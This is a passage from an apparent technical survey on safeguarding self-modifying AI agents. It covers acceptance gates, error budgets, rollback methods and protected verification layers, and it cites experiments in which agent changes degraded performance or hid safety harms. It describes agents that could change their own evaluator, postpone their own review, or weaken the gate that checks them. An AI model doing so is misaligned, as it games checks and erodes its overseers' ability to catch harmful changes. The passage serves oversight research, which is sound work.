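A limit on the share of false acceptances suits small losses that the operator can reverse, since that share is the q in the condition above. For irreversible losses, the chance of any false acceptance is the better measure. Feng and colleagues leave the choice between their two error rates to manufacturers and regulators. One of these rates is a ratio, and a limit on it allows more bad approvals as proven improvements accumulate. This makes sense only if the improvements can make up for the harm.

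Sengupta treats every accepted change as irreversible, but Wu and colleagues point out that an operator can often restore a saved version. They add that restoring it does not recover the computation already used or the improvements the agent might have found on another path.

An operator could also sort changes by the harm they might do. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 tests concern changes that could delete data or spend money. Dividing a 5 per cent error budget among those 100 gives each test a significance level of 0.0005, compared with 0.000005 if all 10,000 share it. For the remaining tests, the operator could limit the share of acceptances that are false. The sorting can go wrong, though, because a harmless-looking edit to an agent's notes may later lead the agent to delete something.

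*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends limiting what any version of the agent can do, using minimal permissions that expire and spending limits on consequential actions. An agent that builds itself a new tool should not automatically get the authority to use it. These limits make each loss smaller, unlike a stricter gate, which reduces the number of losses.

### Undoing changes that do not pay off

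A learner can also accept changes freely and remove the bad ones later. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, described a method that works as follows:

1. At each review, the learner records the time and its total reward so far. It then saves the old value of every setting that it changes before the next review.
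2. At the next review, it calculates its average reward per unit of time since the latest record and since the record before that.
3. If the average since the latest record is higher, it keeps the changes and makes a new record.
4. Otherwise it restores the old settings, deletes the latest record and repeats the comparison with the records that remain.

For example, suppose an agent has solved 100 tasks by hour 100, when it makes change A, and 220 by hour 200, when it makes change B. By hour 300 it has solved 310. Its rate has been 0.9 tasks per hour since B and 1.05 since A, so it undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the 1.03 since the start, so it keeps A. The hours include time spent on learning and testing, so a change has to improve the agent's rate enough to make up for the time spent on it.

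Each change gets credit for everything that happens after it, including later changes that it made possible. A benchmark score taken at acceptance cannot include these later effects. Crediting changes this way can also protect a harmful change if a later one more than makes up for it before the next review.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the method on a program that searched for routes to increasingly distant goals in a maze. When the learner carried its experience from one set of goals to the next, undoing changes reduced the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. It ended with 63 changes, compared with 996 for a learner that never undid any. In another experiment, a program that learned mathematical functions made about 500,000 self-modifications and kept about 200. Both programs succeeded even though they eventually discarded nearly every change they had made.

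The method has no significance level and judges each change on a single stretch of experience, so a useless change can survive or a good one be removed by chance. If the tasks become so hard that reward falls whatever the learner does, it will undo good changes too. The learner can also influence when reviews happen. In the function experiment, a review took place only after five more rewards, so a change that stopped the rewards would have postponed its own review. Schmidhuber and colleagues kept a small probability of trying each instruction, which gave the learner some chance of escaping such a state.

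### What rollback leaves behind

*Exo* (2026) describes an agent architecture that can separately restore the agent's code, its stored data and the environment it works in. Restoration doesn't erase the agent's permanent history, so the agent keeps the evidence of what went wrong. However, restoration doesn't reverse effects outside the system.

Some damage inside the system can also remain after its source is deleted or quarantined. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that harmful skills can remain after an operator deletes the records the agent derived them from. Another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), describes a quarantine that stops agents from retrieving a malicious skill again but does not repair the skills they have already built from it.

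An operator also can't roll back a fault until someone notices it. If an agent accepts one change a day and a fault goes unnoticed for 60 days, restoring the version from before the fault removes 60 days of improvements. The operator could remove only the faulty change, but the later changes passed their tests while it was present, so a cautious operator would test the result as a new candidate.

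Sometimes several accepted changes cause a failure together. *HarnessX* (2026) reports a run in which five accepted edits of the same type made parts of an agent depend on one another, which nobody noticed. The sixth edit then caused a visible regression of 14.0 per cent. The gate was supposed to reject any edit that lost even one previously solved task, but it gave each task two attempts and counted it as solved if either succeeded. If an edit lowers the success rate per attempt from 90 to 70 per cent, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99 to 91 per cent. Each edit could be undone, but undoing only the sixth would have left the weakness that the first five had created.

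*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower decline. Its agents wrote rules for themselves, and a gate decided which to keep. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. The agent went from 1.7 points ahead of an unmodified copy to 1.6 points behind it, although every rule had passed the gate. A second check retested all the rules together, but it used only saved failures and looked for drops of at least five points on a single case, so it could miss small losses spread over many tasks.

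This was the clearest trend among five runs with detailed records (p = 0.02). Chance alone would produce at least one trend that strong in about 10 per cent of sets of five runs, so this run is weak evidence that accumulated rules usually do harm.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes repeating a fixed set of tests after later updates, comparing the results with a recorded baseline, and rolling the agent back if it has drifted. It presents this as a requirement for managing such agents, not as a defence shown to work.

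### When an error damages the gate

A false acceptance is more serious if it weakens the gate, because every later test then becomes less reliable. Suppose a sound gate accepts 0.1 per cent of useless candidates, a damaged gate accepts 10 per cent, and one in ten of the sound gate's false acceptances damages it. The table gives the average number of false acceptances if every candidate is useless. In the last column, someone outside the system has a 1 per cent chance per test of finding and repairing any damage.

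| Tests | Gate cannot be damaged | Damage is permanent | Outside repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 374 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9,010 | 198 |

In a short chain, damage to the gate adds few errors. At first, doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples these extra errors, because damage becomes more likely and has more time to cause them. By 10,000 tests, the gate has a 63 per cent chance of being damaged, and nearly all the errors come from damaged gates. Repair keeps the total number of errors at about twice what it would be with an undamaged gate.

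A stricter level would not prevent all such damage, because a change that truly improves the agent's score could also loosen the gate. Losing the record of spent budget can be just as harmful, since the schedule then restarts at its most lenient levels.

If an agent changes its evaluator, its scores may rise only because the tests got easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests scoring the same saved candidates with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference. The operator can then see which decisions have changed and whether independent results support the new decisions.

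Errors could also become rarer as an agent improves. Suppose that the gate starts with the same 0.1 per cent error rate, one test in ten yields a real improvement, and each improvement helps the agent write better tests, which lowers the error rate by 1 per cent. The average number of false acceptances over an endless chain is then at most

10 × 0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1.

This depends on a steady supply of improvements. If the wait for the next improvement grows by 2 per cent each time, the extra tests outweigh the lower error rate and the total has no limit.

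According to a related theorem that Sengupta cites, a system that changes the data it learns from can still settle down if each update changes the data only slightly. For example, if each adjustment requires another half as large, they add up to twice the first. The theorem assumes a much simpler learning problem than training a language model, and the version the system settles on may not be good.

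### The protected verification layer

The Statistical Gödel Machine protects the gate by putting it out of the agent's reach. Candidates may change the model, its training procedure or the code that does the tasks. They may not change what Wu and colleagues call the protected verification layer, which consists of the evaluator, the access to test data, the code that calculates the statistical evidence and the record of spent budget. Anyone changing this layer, or the quality it measures, needs a separate argument that the new tests are valid. Evidence collected under the old rule cannot justify the change.

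Schmidhuber's original machine could rewrite even its proof searcher, but the agent in the statistical version cannot improve its own gate, so any improvement in testing has to come from outside.

Tayebati and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Their agent can write rules, but its tools cannot reach the evaluator, the gate, the saved test cases or the record of approvals. They assume that the agent does not try to get round these limits. In *Exo*, a separate guardian program installs new versions of the agent's code, but by default it checks only that the code builds, not whether the new version is any better.

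Protection also preserves any faults that the layer already contains. While developing their system, Tayebati and colleagues found that the language models judging the agent penalised it for harmlessly consulting its rules. These consultations were blamed in 14 per cent of the explanations they sampled, and in 0.17 per cent after they gave the judges new instructions. If they had locked the evaluator before finding the mistake, the mistake would have affected every later decision.

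### Harm the test never measured

A gate can work perfectly and still accept a harmful change if it does not measure the harm. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. The gate measures only the reward and the number of steps. Four candidate programs each earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two scored 50 on a hidden safety measure and the other two scored 0.

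Neither a threshold nor more test runs can separate these programs, because all four have the same reward and number of steps. Suppose that one true improvement in 200 also weakens a security check that the benchmark leaves out. After accepting 1,000 true improvements, the agent contains five of these changes on average and has a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one, whether the gate's level is 0.05 or 0.00001.

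DoppelVet looks for a second update with the same test results as the candidate but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model whether the candidate is less safe, showing it the two in both orders. If DoppelVet finds no such alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged. Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of updates. In the table, "harmful" refers to the hidden safety outcome, not the score the gate measures.

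| Gate | Chains with a harmful acceptance | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, using reward and steps | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Four critics, each judging the candidate alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

Under the original gate, a harmful acceptance did not usually ruin the chain. About three quarters of the chains that degraded had recovered by the end, even though Duan and colleagues had switched off monitoring and rollback. Recovery was probably easy here because each accepted update replaced the whole program with another from a small set. When changes build on one another, a later update is less likely to remove an earlier fault by chance.

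DoppelVet's benefit was less certain in customer-service conversations. Agents using the memories it selected broke rules in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 for the original gate, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison also depends on harm being visible in the record of the agent's actions.

Side effects may be common among the changes that agents propose. When the gate replayed saved sessions in the experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, 631 rules fixed the problem that had prompted them. A third of these, 211, also damaged something that had worked before, and a gate that checked only the original problem would have accepted all 211. The gate replayed at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other side effects. Random variation could explain some of the 211, because nobody measured whether repeated replays would give the same verdict.

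### Can correction keep up with new errors?

The argument that cumulative risk defeats long chains assumes that lasting harm keeps occurring at a rate that does not fall fast enough to prevent this, and that nothing removes the harm. Hidden side effects and surviving skills support the second assumption for some kinds of harm. There is much less evidence about the first. DoppelVet's chains lasted ten rounds and TRUST's thirty, too few to show how often lasting harm occurs over thousands of acceptances.

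The opposing case assumes that reviews can detect harm, the operator can reverse it, and the reviews stay sound. Suppose an agent accepts one harmful change every 100 rounds, and each later round has a 5 per cent chance of finding and removing it. Each harmful change then lasts 20 rounds on average, so the agent contains an average of 0.2 harmful changes, whether the chain has run for 1,000 rounds or a million. Without removal, it would contain 100 after 10,000 rounds.

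The success-story experiments and Stockfish's removal of useless code support this view, but in both cases success was easy to measure clearly and a bad change did no lasting damage. If the reviews cannot detect one in ten of the harmful changes, ten undetected harmful changes will have accumulated after 10,000 rounds, however quickly the operator removes the others.

Even fast correction leaves some irreversible harm. Suppose that every harmful change is detectable, but each has a one in 1,000 chance per round of causing permanent damage until it is removed. About 2 per cent of harmful changes will cause such damage before a review removes them. If 100 harmful changes are accepted over 10,000 rounds, about two will cause permanent damage. Finding them twice as fast would reduce that to about one.
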